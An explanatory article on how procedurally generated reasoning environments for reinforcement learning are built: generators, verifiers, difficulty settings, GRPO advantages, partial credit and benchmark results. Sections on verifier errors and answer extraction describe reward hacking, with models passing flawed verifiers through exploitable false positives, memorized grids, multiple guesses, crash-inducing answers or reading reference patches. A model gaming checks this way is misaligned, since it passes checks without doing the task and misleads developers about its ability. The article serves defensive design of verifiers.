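# Procedurally generated reasoning environments: how they are built and what they can measure

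## What a reasoning environment is and what it is used for

A reasoning environment consists of a program that generates problems of a single type, a program that checks the answers, and the text that presents each problem. Researchers and AI companies use these environments to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to test how well those models reason. Most of the problems are puzzles or small exercises in arithmetic, logic, graphs and algorithms. Because programs write the problems and grade the answers, a single environment can supply as many problems as a training run needs.

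Sorting is a simple example. The environment holds a *prompt template*, a fixed text with gaps, such as "Sort these [N] numbers in ascending order: [numbers]". A *generator* takes a random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices), draws the numbers and fills the gaps. The finished question, such as "Sort these 5 numbers in ascending order: 41, 7, 19, 88, 3", is one *instance*. The *verifier* sorts the same numbers with an ordinary program and compares the result with the model's text reply. The *difficulty level* is a whole number that controls the length of the list, with higher levels giving longer lists. The task is meant to make the model work through the steps in words, without a sorting program to call.

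*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and defines an environment as a tuple E = (I, P, R), where I is the input template and P and R are programs, the problem generator and the verifier. At difficulty level d, a non-negative integer, the generator samples parameters p ~ P_d. For sorting, p consists of the array's length and its elements. Putting p into the template gives the concrete input I_p. The same p also determines the concrete verifier R_p, which maps any output o to a real-valued reward R_p(o).

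The definition leaves the difficulty scale and the method of checking answers to whoever writes the environment. Each environment has its own rule for turning d into p, so level 5 in sorting and level 5 in Sudoku share no common scale. R doesn't need a stored solution. For Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues' verifier checks the rows, columns and subgrids, because a puzzle may have several valid solutions. Other groups define an environment more narrowly. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses a pair (G, V) of generator and validator, in which V returns only 0 or 1 and a hidden state determines one correct answer that a solver program computes. In *TRON*, the visual suite of Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), the generator computes the answer before it draws the picture, and the verifier compares the model's answer with that one. This kind of verifier is reliable only if no other answer is valid.

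### Training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make outputs that received a high reward more probable. In the version that shaped the first chatbots, the reward came from a second model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check. In a guide for developers, NVIDIA recommends RLVR for tasks where code can check correctness, such as solving math problems with exact answers or writing programs that must pass tests. It suggests starting with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise.

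Even a binary reward can combine several conditions. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a response 1 if the answer is correct and the model has put both its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm in most of this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One step goes as follows. The trainer takes a problem and samples a group of G responses to it from the current model. These responses are called *rollouts*. The verifier scores each one, which gives rewards r_1 to r_G. The trainer then converts each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better that rollout did than the rest of its group:

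A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, the trainer changes the model's parameters to make the words in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. These changes are proportional to the size of A_i, within a limit on how far one step may go.

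If two rollouts in a group of eight, the size Yang and colleagues use, are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

The formula gives rare successes more weight. A correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight, but about +0.58 if six are correct. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues drop such groups from the update, and Zeng and colleagues keep sampling new prompts until they have a full batch without them. A problem is therefore useful for GRPO only if the current model solves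 it sometimes but not always, which is a large part of why difficulty matters so much in the design of environments.

The advantage also applies to the whole rollout. The verifier checks only the answer, so a response that reaches the right number through muddled reasoning gets the same +1.73 as one with clear reasoning.

### When the verifier is wrong

Everything in that calculation depends on the rewards, which a verifier can get wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the rate ρ+ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and ρ− is the share of correct answers it rejects.

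In the group of eight, suppose the verifier accepts one of the six wrong answers. Three rollouts now have reward 1, and each gets an advantage of about +1.29. The wrong answer's advantage was −0.58 before, so training now reinforces it as strongly as the two correct answers, whose advantage has shrunk. Suppose instead that the verifier rejects one of the two correct answers. The other correct rollout gets +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38, so training pushes the model away from a correct response.

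Because ρ+ is measured over wrong answers and ρ− over correct ones, their effect depends on how often the model is correct. A false-positive rate that hardly matters on easy problems can therefore matter a lot on hard ones. If a model answers 10 problems in 100 correctly, a verifier with ρ− = 0 and ρ+ = 0.05 accepts the 10 correct answers and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones. Almost a third of the rewarded answers are then wrong, although the verifier errs on only 4.5% of responses. If the model improves to 90 correct answers in 100, the wrong share of the rewarded answers falls to about half a percent.

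The danger from errors depends on what triggers them as well as on their rates. The probability of a *random error* depends only on whether the response is correct, so the model can't change the odds except by being right. A *systematic error* is tied to some other property of the problem or the response, such as its format.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from Enigmata, a suite of puzzles. In two families of problems about Hamiltonian paths (routes through a network that visit every point once), the verifier never accepted the answer that no such path exists. Averaged over all instances, ρ− might have looked modest, but it was 100% on instances with no path. In the number game Countdown, where the player must reach a target using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the verifier also accepted other operators. A systematic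 false positive like this is an *exploitable false positive* if the model triggers it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the model gains reward by passing the verifier's test without doing the intended task.

### Why suites arose

Before generated environments, developers mostly took checkable problems from existing collections. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, describe the two usual sources as question-and-answer pairs written by people, which are expensive, and material scraped from the internet, which they consider neither sustainable nor reliable. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset for this kind of training, required roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build.

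A fixed dataset also becomes less useful for training as a model improves. The model solves more of the problems on every attempt, so the rollouts in each group receive the same reward and the advantages go to zero. Zeng and colleagues point to ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model whose developers trained it for more than 20,000 GPU hours on a large and varied dataset until progress saturated. Leakage is a separate problem. Yang and colleagues observe that newer vision-language models are trained on many popular reasoning datasets in earlier phases, so a model has often seen much of the material before reinforcement learning begins. This exposure also makes the datasets unreliable as tests.

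Procedural generation can, at least in principle, resolve all of these complaints, and the idea predates language models. In *REASONING CORE*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) trace it to studies of generalization in reinforcement learning, including the 2020 work of Cobbe and colleagues on Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are created by a program. Because new levels were always available, researchers could test whether an agent had learned the game or only the levels it had practised on.

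For language models, the step came in early 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 had drawn wide attention to RLVR. In *Logic-RL*, Gao, Ren and colleagues trained models on synthetic logic puzzles because they could control the complexity and check the answers easily. Liu and colleagues note that such work generally used one kind of puzzle, and they wanted many kinds. Benchmarks with a wide range of logic tasks already existed, but almost none came with published code for generating the problems. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote their own generators for 33 of SynLogic's 35 tasks and took the data for the other two from open sources.

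SynLogic, Reasoning Gym and *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) all appeared in May 2025. Larger and more specialized suites followed.

| Suite | Date | Environments | Intended use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | May 2025 | over 100 | RLVR and evaluation, text only | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| SynLogic | May 2025 | 35 | RLVR on logic tasks | Liu and colleagues |
| Enigmata | May 2025 | 36, in 7 categories | RLVR and analysis of puzzle solving | *Enigmata* |
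| RLVE-Gym | November 2025 | 400 | RLVR with difficulty that follows the model's progress | Zeng and colleagues |
| TRON | June 2026 | 520, in 5 groups | RLVR for models that read images | Yang and colleagues |
| Reasoning Core | August 2026 | 50 | supervised fine-tuning; its scorers also work as rewards | Sileo and colleagues |

Reasoning Core differs somewhat from the other environments because it is also designed for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer, with no rollouts and no reward. It was therefore designed with attention to how each reference answer reads as well as how the scorer judges a free response. Sileo and colleagues counted 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym's code, while the Reasoning Gym paper gives only "over 100".

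The counts are a poor guide to breadth, because authors divide tasks into environments differently. Enigmata's 36 families include four of sliding puzzles and two of Hamiltonian paths. In TRON, a single environment about angles ranges from one step of deduction in a triangle at level 0 to four steps over parallel lines at level 9, which another author might have split into several environments. Machines may also be creating a growing share of the environments. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* reports that AI agents expanded 400 seed families into 953 over two rounds, with automatic filters to remove ill-posed tasks.

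Environments still take work to write, and some subjects are poorly suited to them. Liu and colleagues say the main difficulty is that every task needs its own set of rules. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators work poorly in domains that require extensive knowledge or creativity, or where answers have no fixed structure. The suites therefore tend to contain problems with short answers that a program can check, and results on them are primarily evidence about problems of that sort.

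### Use by model developers

At least two companies have done some of this work publicly. Most of the researchers behind SynLogic worked at MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language models. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes its own models, lists the environments it trains on.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main reinforcement learning stage with 21 environments and 37 datasets, spanning mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, long documents, puzzles and the use of software tools. The paper lists Reasoning Gym among them. For each update, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, for a total of 4,096 rollouts. The developer guide gives a total of about 1.2 million rollouts for the stage, which comes to roughly 290 updates. The engineers first removed prompts that the model answered correctly every time, then ordered the rest by difficulty. They found that training on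 all the environments together brought stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

The one-sentence entry for Reasoning Gym in that list does not give the suite's share of the training mix or any separate measurement of its contribution. The entry is good evidence that a large developer thought generated reasoning tasks were worth including, but it does not show how much they helped.

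NVIDIA has kept the approach in later models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports one joint stage over all available environments, with inductive reasoning among the targets, and doubles the batch to 8,192 rollouts. It also reports that as the number of environments grew, each domain contributed fewer samples to a batch, which diluted its learning signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps the batch size and sends each environment's samples to its own verifier or reward model.

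NeMo Gym is the software that connects all this. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) introduces it as a collection of reinforcement learning environments. Its model servers produce text, its agent servers run the rollouts, and its resource servers compute the rewards. The training loop handles a sorting task and a customer-service task the same way because each returns a number.

This makes the infrastructure flexible, but it also means that terms are used loosely. In NVIDIA's guide, a "verifier" can be a set of tests or a simulator, but also a second language model acting as judge or a reward model trained on human preferences. Some of the 21 environments therefore fall outside the definition at the start of this section, so the figure is not a count of reasoning environments.

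Software engineering tasks are the easiest to confuse with generated ones because they also come with an automatic check. In one stage of training for Nemotron 3 Super, each rollout opens a container with a copy of a real code repository. The model writes a patch for an issue reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. NVIDIA ran this stage separately because these rollouts take much longer and need far more text.

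These are *collected* tasks. A programmer found and described each bug, and the supply depends on how many suitable repositories exist. No seed produces a new issue, and no level setting makes one slightly harder. The model may also be able to find the solution. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had to delete later commits from the repository inside the container and block downloads from GitHub so that the model could not read the reference patch. The instance "sort 41, 7, 19, 88, 3" has no commit history that could reveal the answer. Its weak points are the generator that drew the numbers and the verifier that checks the reply, and a fault in either can recur in every instance the environment produces.

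## How generators, difficulty settings and verifiers are written

A verifier is only as reliable as its basis for judging an answer, so whoever writes an environment must first choose among three methods, each of which can fail in different ways. The generator can write a problem and run a solver on it, or start from a solution and build the problem around it. The third method stores no answer, and the verifier checks the model's proposed answer against the rules of the problem.

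### Where the answer comes from

Running a solver is the most direct method. Zeng and colleagues adapted many of RLVE-Gym's environments from programming competitions, in which contestants write a program and the judges run it on test cases. The verifier runs the program, while the model has to work out the result of a test case by reasoning alone. Sileo and colleagues use existing tools in a similar way for Reasoning Core. For a question about a table, the generator writes a query and the database engine DuckDB runs it. For a question about logic, an automated theorem prover checks whether one statement follows from others.

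The solver's answer is correct for the problem it received, which isn't always the problem in the prompt. In early versions of their own tasks, Sileo and colleagues found discrepancies between ordinary mathematical notation and Python's arithmetic. Their generator now evaluates an expression either with exact fractions or by Python's rules, and the prompt includes a cue wherever the two would give different results. Several plans may also be equally short, but a search returns only one, so Reasoning Core's planning task chooses among them using a fixed rule on the order of actions. Solving takes longer as problems grow, and for some kinds of puzzle it soon becomes impractically slow.

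A generator can avoid solving a hard problem by choosing the solution first and building the problem from it. In RLVE-Gym's integration environment, the generator builds a random function F, differentiates it with SymPy, a Python package for symbolic mathematics, and shows the model only the derivative. The model must find a function that has this derivative. Differentiation is mechanical, but many simple functions have no antiderivative that can be written in terms of ordinary functions, so SymPy might fail to integrate a function drawn at random.

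The hidden solution may not be the only correct one. F + 7 has the same derivative as F, and a Sudoku grid with some of its cells masked may have several completions. Either the verifier or the generator can handle this. Zeng and colleagues' verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the prompt, so it accepts both F and F + 7. For several of their tasks, Sileo and colleagues instead discard any instance with more than one answer. In one of these tasks, the model must supply a missing line in a proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The generator compiles the proof with each candidate line and keeps the instance only if exactly one works. Such uniqueness checks use up some of the computation saved by starting from a solution.

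A verifier that checks constraints doesn't need a stored answer. Zeng and colleagues use one for Hamiltonian paths. Their generator puts the N vertices of a graph in random order, draws a directed edge from each vertex to the next so that a path exists, and then adds more edges at random. The verifier doesn't use that order. It checks that the model's list contains every vertex once and that an edge joins each vertex to the next, which takes N − 1 lookups. No known method finds such a path quickly in every graph, so the environment can pose problems that its author couldn't solve in a reasonable time.

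A verifier that checks answers against a puzzle's constraints can omit one. A Sudoku verifier that tests the rows, columns and subgrids but ignores the clues will accept any correctly completed grid, so a model could earn full reward by memorizing one. Checking constraints can confirm that a path through a graph is valid, but not that it is the shortest or that no path exists. For those questions, the author needs a solver or a way of constructing the problem that guarantees the answer.

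### A 4 × 4 Sudoku from seed to score

Stojanovski and colleagues' suite includes a 4 × 4 Sudoku with 8 to 12 empty cells. The pseudocode below describes a similar environment. It hides a solution as Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku generator does, and it uses their scores: +1 for a valid grid, 0 for a grid that breaks a rule, and −1 for a reply without a readable grid.

```
generate(seed, level):
    rng  = random number generator started from seed
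    grid = 1 2 3 4 / 3 4 1 2 / 2 1 4 3 / 4 3 2 1
    use rng to swap rows within the top pair and the bottom pair
    use rng to swap columns within the left pair and the right pair
    use rng to relabel the digits
    empty  = min(8 + level, 12)
    puzzle = grid with that many randomly chosen cells masked
    return puzzle

verify(puzzle, reply):
    answer = last block of four lines with four numbers each
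    if there is no such block:             return -1
    if answer changes a clue in puzzle:    return 0
    if a row, column or 2x2 subgrid
       does not contain 1, 2, 3 and 4:     return 0
    return +1
```

The swaps and the relabeling turn one solved grid into another, so the generator never has to solve anything. Suppose that seed 7 at level 0 leads to no swaps and to a relabeling that turns 1 into 4, 3 into 1 and 4 into 3. The hidden grid then has the rows 4 2 1 3, 1 3 4 2, 2 4 3 1 and 3 1 2 4. The generator masks eight cells, which leaves this instance:

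```
4 _ 1 _
_ 3 _ 2
2 _ 3 _
3 _ 2 _
```

The prompt template adds the rules and asks for the completed grid, with spaces between the numbers and each row on its own line.

The clues force the top two rows, 4 2 1 3 and 1 3 4 2, but not the bottom two. Each bottom row is still missing a 1 and a 4, and these can be arranged in two ways. Three possible replies, all with the correct top half, show how this affects the verifier.

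| Reply | Third row | Fourth row | Cells that match the hidden grid | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 4 3 1 | 3 1 2 4 | 16 of 16 | yes | +1 |
| B | 2 1 3 4 | 3 4 2 1 | 12 of 16 | yes | +1 |
| C | 2 1 3 4 | 3 1 2 4 | 14 of 16 | no | 0 |

Reply C is wrong because it has two 1s in the second column and two 4s in the fourth. A verifier that compared each reply with the hidden grid would accept A and reject B, which is a false negative because B is also a valid solution. Giving partial credit for matching cells would be worse, since C would earn 0.875 and B only 0.75.

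The number of empty cells does not reliably indicate whether a puzzle has only one solution. The example in Stojanovski and colleagues' paper has only four clues, but they determine every other cell. The puzzle above has eight clues and two solutions, because none of the clues rules out either arrangement of 1 and 4. To guarantee a unique solution, a generator therefore has to search for a second one before it accepts a grid.

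### Difficulty settings

In the pseudocode, the level controls only the number of masked cells, but most environments have more settings to adjust. Stojanovski and colleagues divide their generators' parameters into three groups. *Difficulty parameters* directly control complexity, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. *Structural parameters* determine basic properties of the problem, such as the number of dimensions or the depth of a proof. *Stylistic parameters* change the presentation, such as variable names or number formats, and are not supposed to affect difficulty.

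Their puzzle about truth-tellers and liars has all three kinds of parameter. The number of people is a difficulty parameter, the nesting of their statements is a structural one, and the choice to call the two groups "sages" and "fools" instead of "knights" and "knaves" is a stylistic one. The boundaries between these kinds are loose, since a deeper proof is usually harder and the code for this puzzle lists the limit on nesting under "difficulty". Researchers would also have to test whether a change of wording leaves a problem equally hard for a language model.

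A user sets many of these parameters as ranges. For the tests in their paper, Stojanovski and colleagues wrote an easy and a hard configuration for each task. In the task of spelling a word backward, easy words have 3 to 10 letters and hard ones have 5 to 20, so a seven-letter word can appear in either. In the task of reading a square matrix in spiral order, the size rises from 2 to 10 in the easy configuration to 25 to 50 in the hard one. For splitting a string into palindromes, the two configurations are identical. "Hard" is therefore defined separately for each task, and an average over all the hard tasks combines tasks whose parameters changed greatly with tasks whose parameters changed little or not at all.

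Zeng and colleagues follow a stricter rule, under which every easier problem in an environment must be a subproblem of a harder one or reducible to it. Sorting satisfies the rule because a model that can sort any list of N + 1 numbers can also sort any list of N by adding a number smaller than all the others, sorting the longer list, and dropping the first entry. Similarly, a model that can integrate the derivative of any function built from N + 1 components can do the same for any function f built from N, because f and f + 1 have the same derivative.

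The rule orders the levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. It is also about solving *every* problem at a level, so a particular list of eight numbers that happens to be almost sorted may be easier for a model than a badly shuffled list of seven.

The same difficulty level can produce problems of very different sizes in different environments. Zeng and colleagues publish the formulas they use to turn the level d into problem sizes. The list in the sorting task has roughly 3 × 1.1^d items, while a graph in the Hamiltonian path task has d + 3 vertices. A Sudoku has subgrids of N by M cells, where N and M are each at most d + 2, and the full grid has NM rows and NM columns. These formulas give the following sizes.

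| RLVE-Gym environment | What the level controls | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | numbers in the list | 3 | about 5 | about 8 |
| Hamiltonian path | vertices in the graph | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Integration | nodes in the expression for F | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Minimum of a polynomial | degree | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Sudoku | largest possible grid | 4 × 4 | 49 × 49 | 144 × 144 |

The same difficulty level can differ widely in how hard it is from one environment to another. At level 5, one environment asks the model to sort about five numbers, and another may ask it to fill in a grid of 2,401 cells. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model in 256 environments and let the level in each rise with the model's success, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

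Reasoning Core also has a single number for difficulty, which a function in each task converts into parameters such as the length of a plan or the number of variables. Task authors can replace this function. Because it is a formula rather than a list of presets, users can request higher levels than the task author planned for. Sileo and colleagues guarantee by convention that computing time stays practical for every generator up to level 5, but this doesn't make level 5 equally hard for a model across the 50 tasks.

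The only way to put levels on a common scale is to measure how often some model succeeds at them. Yang and colleagues did this for TRON's 520 visual environments with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images. They sampled ten problems per environment at each of four levels. The average pass rate was 72.8% at level 0, 59.9% at level 3, 48.0% at level 6 and 41.3% at level 9, so higher levels are harder on average. Ten problems per level are too few to establish the order of levels within any one environment. The scale is also specific to Qwen3-VL-4B, since different environments might be hard for another model.

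### Extracting and checking the answer

A model's reply usually contains reasoning as well as an answer, so the verifier first has to extract the answer. Environments generally ask for it in a particular form or between particular tags. The Sudoku verifier above takes the last grid in the reply. If it searched for any valid grid, a model could write out many guesses and get credit for the best one. One of Stojanovski and colleagues' tasks asks whether a detector is "on", "off" or "undetermined", and a verifier that only looked for the correct word would accept a reply that mentioned all three. An extraction rule that is too strict, on the other hand, rejects correct answers over details such as a stray quotation mark.

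A verifier can check an answer in four main ways. *Exact match* compares the answer's text with a stored string. It is fast and predictable, and it works well for a single integer or a choice from a list, but it produces false negatives when a correct answer can be written in several forms.

*Normalized match* converts both answers to a common form before comparing them. Reasoning Core's scorers ignore the order of elements in a set, and they treat two expressions in the lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions, as equal if they differ only in variable names. Numbers are harder to handle. One geometry problem in Reasoning Gym has the stored answer (0.304, −1.217), which is the exact point (7/23, −28/23) rounded to three decimal places. A model that replies with the fractions has found the right point but ignored the instruction to round. The author must decide whether rounding is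 part of the task and, if the verifier allows small numerical differences, how large they can be before it accepts wrong answers.

*Constraint checking*, as in the Sudoku example, can accept answers that the author never saw.

Verification by *execution* means running the answer. Reasoning Core's scorers carry out a proposed plan step by step, compile a proof, or run a program on test cases. A proof that compiles is correct, at least for the formal statement in the prompt, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. To reduce this risk in its program-writing task, Reasoning Core keeps adding examples that rule out simpler wrong programs, and it confirms the intended program on cases that the prompt doesn't show.

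Execution and constraint checking accept many answers, but supervised fine-tuning needs a single target text. Sileo and colleagues therefore give each instance one *canonical* answer for training, chosen by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order for the members of a set, and a scorer that accepts any valid answer in evaluation or reinforcement learning. In the Sudoku instance above, fine-tuning on the hidden grid trains the model to write 4 in the second cell of the third row. A 1 there is equally correct but requires different numbers in three later cells. Without a fixed rule, the training data could mix both versions at random, leaving the model no basis for choosing between them. Sileo and colleagues chose canonical answers to avoid these early arbitrary choices, especially in plans, proofs and programs.

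### Partial credit and format rewards

A binary reward gives a nearly sorted list the same score as nonsense. Many of Zeng and colleagues' verifiers instead give partial credit, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the sorting environment, an unreadable answer scores −1 and a list of the wrong length scores −0.5. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)^10, where x is the number of positions that match the correct list and N is its length. For the Hamiltonian path, the reward is (x/(N − 1))^5, where x is the number of steps that follow a real edge and N is the number of vertices. The high powers keep the reward for poor answers small, so a list with three of five numbers in place scores only 0.006.

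A single mistake lowers the reward less in a longer problem. One wrong position in a list of five gives a reward of 0.11, and one in a list of 20 gives 0.60. The choice of power is a judgment about how much an almost correct answer is worth, but the same power produces a different reward for such an answer at each level of difficulty.

The effect on training also depends on the algorithm. Partial credit helps GRPO on hard problems because a group of eight wrong rollouts can still have different rewards and so produce a learning signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. If one rollout gets a reward of 0.006 and the other seven get 0, the best one has an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a correct answer among seven failures. Raising the score to the tenth power therefore shrinks the reward without shrinking its influence on training.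 If partial credit favors a bad habit, as the cell-matching score did for reply C, GRPO can reinforce that habit as strongly as it would a correct answer.

Format rewards raise a related problem, because the total reward can rise without any gain in accuracy. In their experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer and a separate 0.2 for proper formatting. A penalty for unreadable answers has much the same effect. If four rollouts in a group of eight are unreadable and score −1, while the other four are readable but wrong and score 0, the readable wrong answers each get an advantage of +1, and training makes them more likely. This may be useful early in training, since the verifier can't reward a correct answer that it can't parse. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the sharp rise in reward at the start of their training runs to the model learning the format,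 and they exclude the format reward from their results tables.

### When the solver fails

A verifier that relies on external software can fail before it determines whether an answer is correct. A theorem prover may run out of time, or a program written by the model may loop forever or delete files. Sileo and colleagues run such programs isolated from the rest of the system (*sandboxing*), with limits on time and memory. They also give no credit when the verifier fails, because otherwise a model could learn to write answers that crash it.

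Under this rule, a correct proof that takes too long to compile gets no reward, which makes it a false negative. These errors are probably systematic, because long or unusual answers are most likely to hit the time limit. Reasoning Core therefore records verifier failures separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, problems that cause timeouts would look like problems the model can't solve. An engineer who sees many timeouts at high difficulty levels can raise the time limit or remove those levels.

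Over time, software updates can make the same seed produce a different instance or a different score. A new version of a solver may choose a different plan from several of equal length, or reject a formula that the old version accepted. Sileo and colleagues fix the version of every dependency, distribute the solvers in containers, and store accepted instances. For each experiment, they also record the generator's version and a fingerprint of its behavior so that other groups can tell whether they are using the same task.

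Every generator in Reasoning Core comes with a short automatic test. It checks, among other things, that the stored answer receives full credit, that the scorer doesn't accept every unrelated answer, and that an empty or garbled answer doesn't crash it. Sileo and colleagues warn that these tests don't establish that a task is correct or that its answer is unique. In the Sudoku example, an environment whose verifier compared replies with the hidden grid would pass, because the hidden grid would get full credit and unrelated grids would get none. The fault would appear only when somebody submitted reply B.

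### Environments written by language models

Writing all this by hand is slow, so an obvious alternative is to have a language model write the environments. Zeng and colleagues tried this with the strongest models of the time while building RLVE-Gym in 2025, and found it hard to maintain quality without human help. The models tended to write ambiguous prompts, generators that were inefficient or produced invalid or repetitive problems, and verifiers that mishandled the variety of replies models give. They also struggled to design tasks whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, such as the integration environment. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand. They describe their trial of language models as a preliminary exploration, so it is more a report of experience than a measurement, and models have improved considerably since.

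Some later systems, such as the one in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, still have a language model do the writing and then filter its work. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model less to get wrong by setting the mathematics and the scoring before the model writes anything.

Their pipeline starts by sampling the parameters of a standard optimization problem. In an inventory problem, these might be the demand for each product, the shared storage capacity and the fee for placing an order. An ordinary solver then computes two numbers: u*, the best possible result, and u₀, the result of a simple default policy. Together they fix the reward for a model whose decisions achieve a result u:

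r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the default policy earns 200 and the best possible one 1,000, a model that earns 600 gets a reward of 0.5. The next step is the first to use a language model, the *setter*, which receives the parameters and a passage from a real document and writes a scenario, a database, a set of software tools and the instructions. The inventory problem might become restocking a hardware shop. The model in training doesn't see the parameters. It has to use the tools to find out what it needs, and each order affects what it can do later, so these environments test action over many steps as well as reasoning. Episodes average about 60 turns.

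Finally, the pipeline runs each candidate environment and rejects or regenerates those that fail. Shen and colleagues report 3,300 accepted environments, each costing one to three cents. In an audit of a separate sample, every environment ran, repeated runs gave the same results, and no result exceeded the stored optimum.

This order of work prevents a language model from inventing a wrong answer key, but some of the other dangers that Zeng and colleagues named remain. The setter still writes the tools and the instructions, and a misleading description can make an environment unfair even when the reward is exact. The pipeline checks whether an environment reproduces the solver's results only if a program exists that can operate the environment's tools. The optimum also assumes full knowledge of the parameters, so a model that has to discover them may be unable to reach a reward of 1 however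 well it acts.

The 3,300 training environments also come from only three families of mathematical problem, with different parameters and settings. RLVE-Gym would count each family as one environment and each draw of parameters as an instance. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), proposes a test that could settle how to count them. A new environment must change the process that the model interacts with, such as the available actions or their effects, while new goals under the same rules are only new tasks. By that standard, a new Sudoku is a new task. One of Shen and colleagues' shops might qualify as a new environment if it has its own tools, but not if it only renames the products.

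### Images and other languages

A visual environment adds a drawing step. In TRON, the difficulty level first selects a type of problem, such as finding the third angle of a triangle. The generator picks the two known angles at random, say 55° and 70°, and a formula gives the answer, 55°. A program then draws the triangle with the third angle marked "x = ?", and the generator chooses one of several wordings for the question. Because the formula has already given the answer, the verifier doesn't have to interpret the picture.

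The picture can still be wrong even when the stored answer is correct. If a label covers a line or the drawing comes out blank, the model has no fair way to find the answer. Yang and colleagues generated 8,320 test problems and checked whether each image had a reasonable size and visible content, whether the question and answer were present, and whether the verifier accepted the right answer and rejected a fixed wrong one. Generation succeeded for 99.1% of the problems. Yang and colleagues rewrote the 18 environments, out of 520, that fell below the top grade. These checks catch blank or missing images more readily than a label in a confusing place, and a single fixed wrong answer tests a verifier only lightly.

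Translating a task mainly affects its prompt template. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, by Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, translates the templates of 94 Reasoning Gym tasks and can generate the same problems in 14 languages, so a researcher can compare a model's performance on one problem across languages. Some tasks needed changes to the template or the code to sound natural in the new language. Native speakers validated the translations in 10 of the 14 languages. In the other four, a mistranslated rule would appear in every problem the template produces and could go unnoticed.

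## Tests of fixed models on generated tasks

The simplest experiment with a suite involves no training. A researcher gives generated problems to a trained model without worked examples (a *zero-shot* test) and compares the verifier's scores at different difficulty levels. Because the generator controls the difficulty, the researcher can plot scores against it, and much of the debate about these tests concerns what a steep fall in that curve means.

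### Scores from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a broad test of 2026 models on Reasoning Gym, but similar suites have recent scores. In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues tested two models, Flash (300 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion), on the 50 tasks of Reasoning Core. They ran Flash in a quick mode, Instant, and in High, a mode with much more reasoning before the answer. In High mode, Flash had a mean reward below 0.75 on 18 tasks and at least 0.90 on another 18.

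On the 18 tasks that Flash High nearly solved, Flash Instant averaged 0.61 and Pro Instant 0.62. Pro's fivefold advantage in parameters therefore made almost no difference, while longer reasoning added about 0.3 or more. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of longer reasoning, because Sileo and colleagues chose these tasks because Flash High did well on them. But they report that longer reasoning also helped more consistently than greater size across the suite. They warn that a low reward may mean either that a task is hard or that its data is malformed.

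In an earlier test in March 2026, Sileo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 models 200 problems per task at difficulty level 0 and another 200 at level 5. The models failed more often at level 5 on most tasks but not all, so for some tasks a higher level didn't reliably mean a harder problem.

*Gym-V* (2026) reports scores for nine models on generated problems with images. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored only 40.1 on abstract visual patterns. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 44.5 over seven categories, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model more than twice its size, averaged 24.3. Scores dropped steeply as the problems became harder, which *Gym-V* calls a "difficulty cliff".

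### Reasoning Gym and the difficulty cliff

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski et al., 2025) found that three models trained for reasoning did best on its hard configurations: OpenAI's o3-mini with 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 with 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini with 55.1%. Among general-purpose models, Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. Even the best models stayed below 50% on games and on the "cognition" tasks, many of which describe a visual pattern in text. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the paper's interpretation of them is still common.

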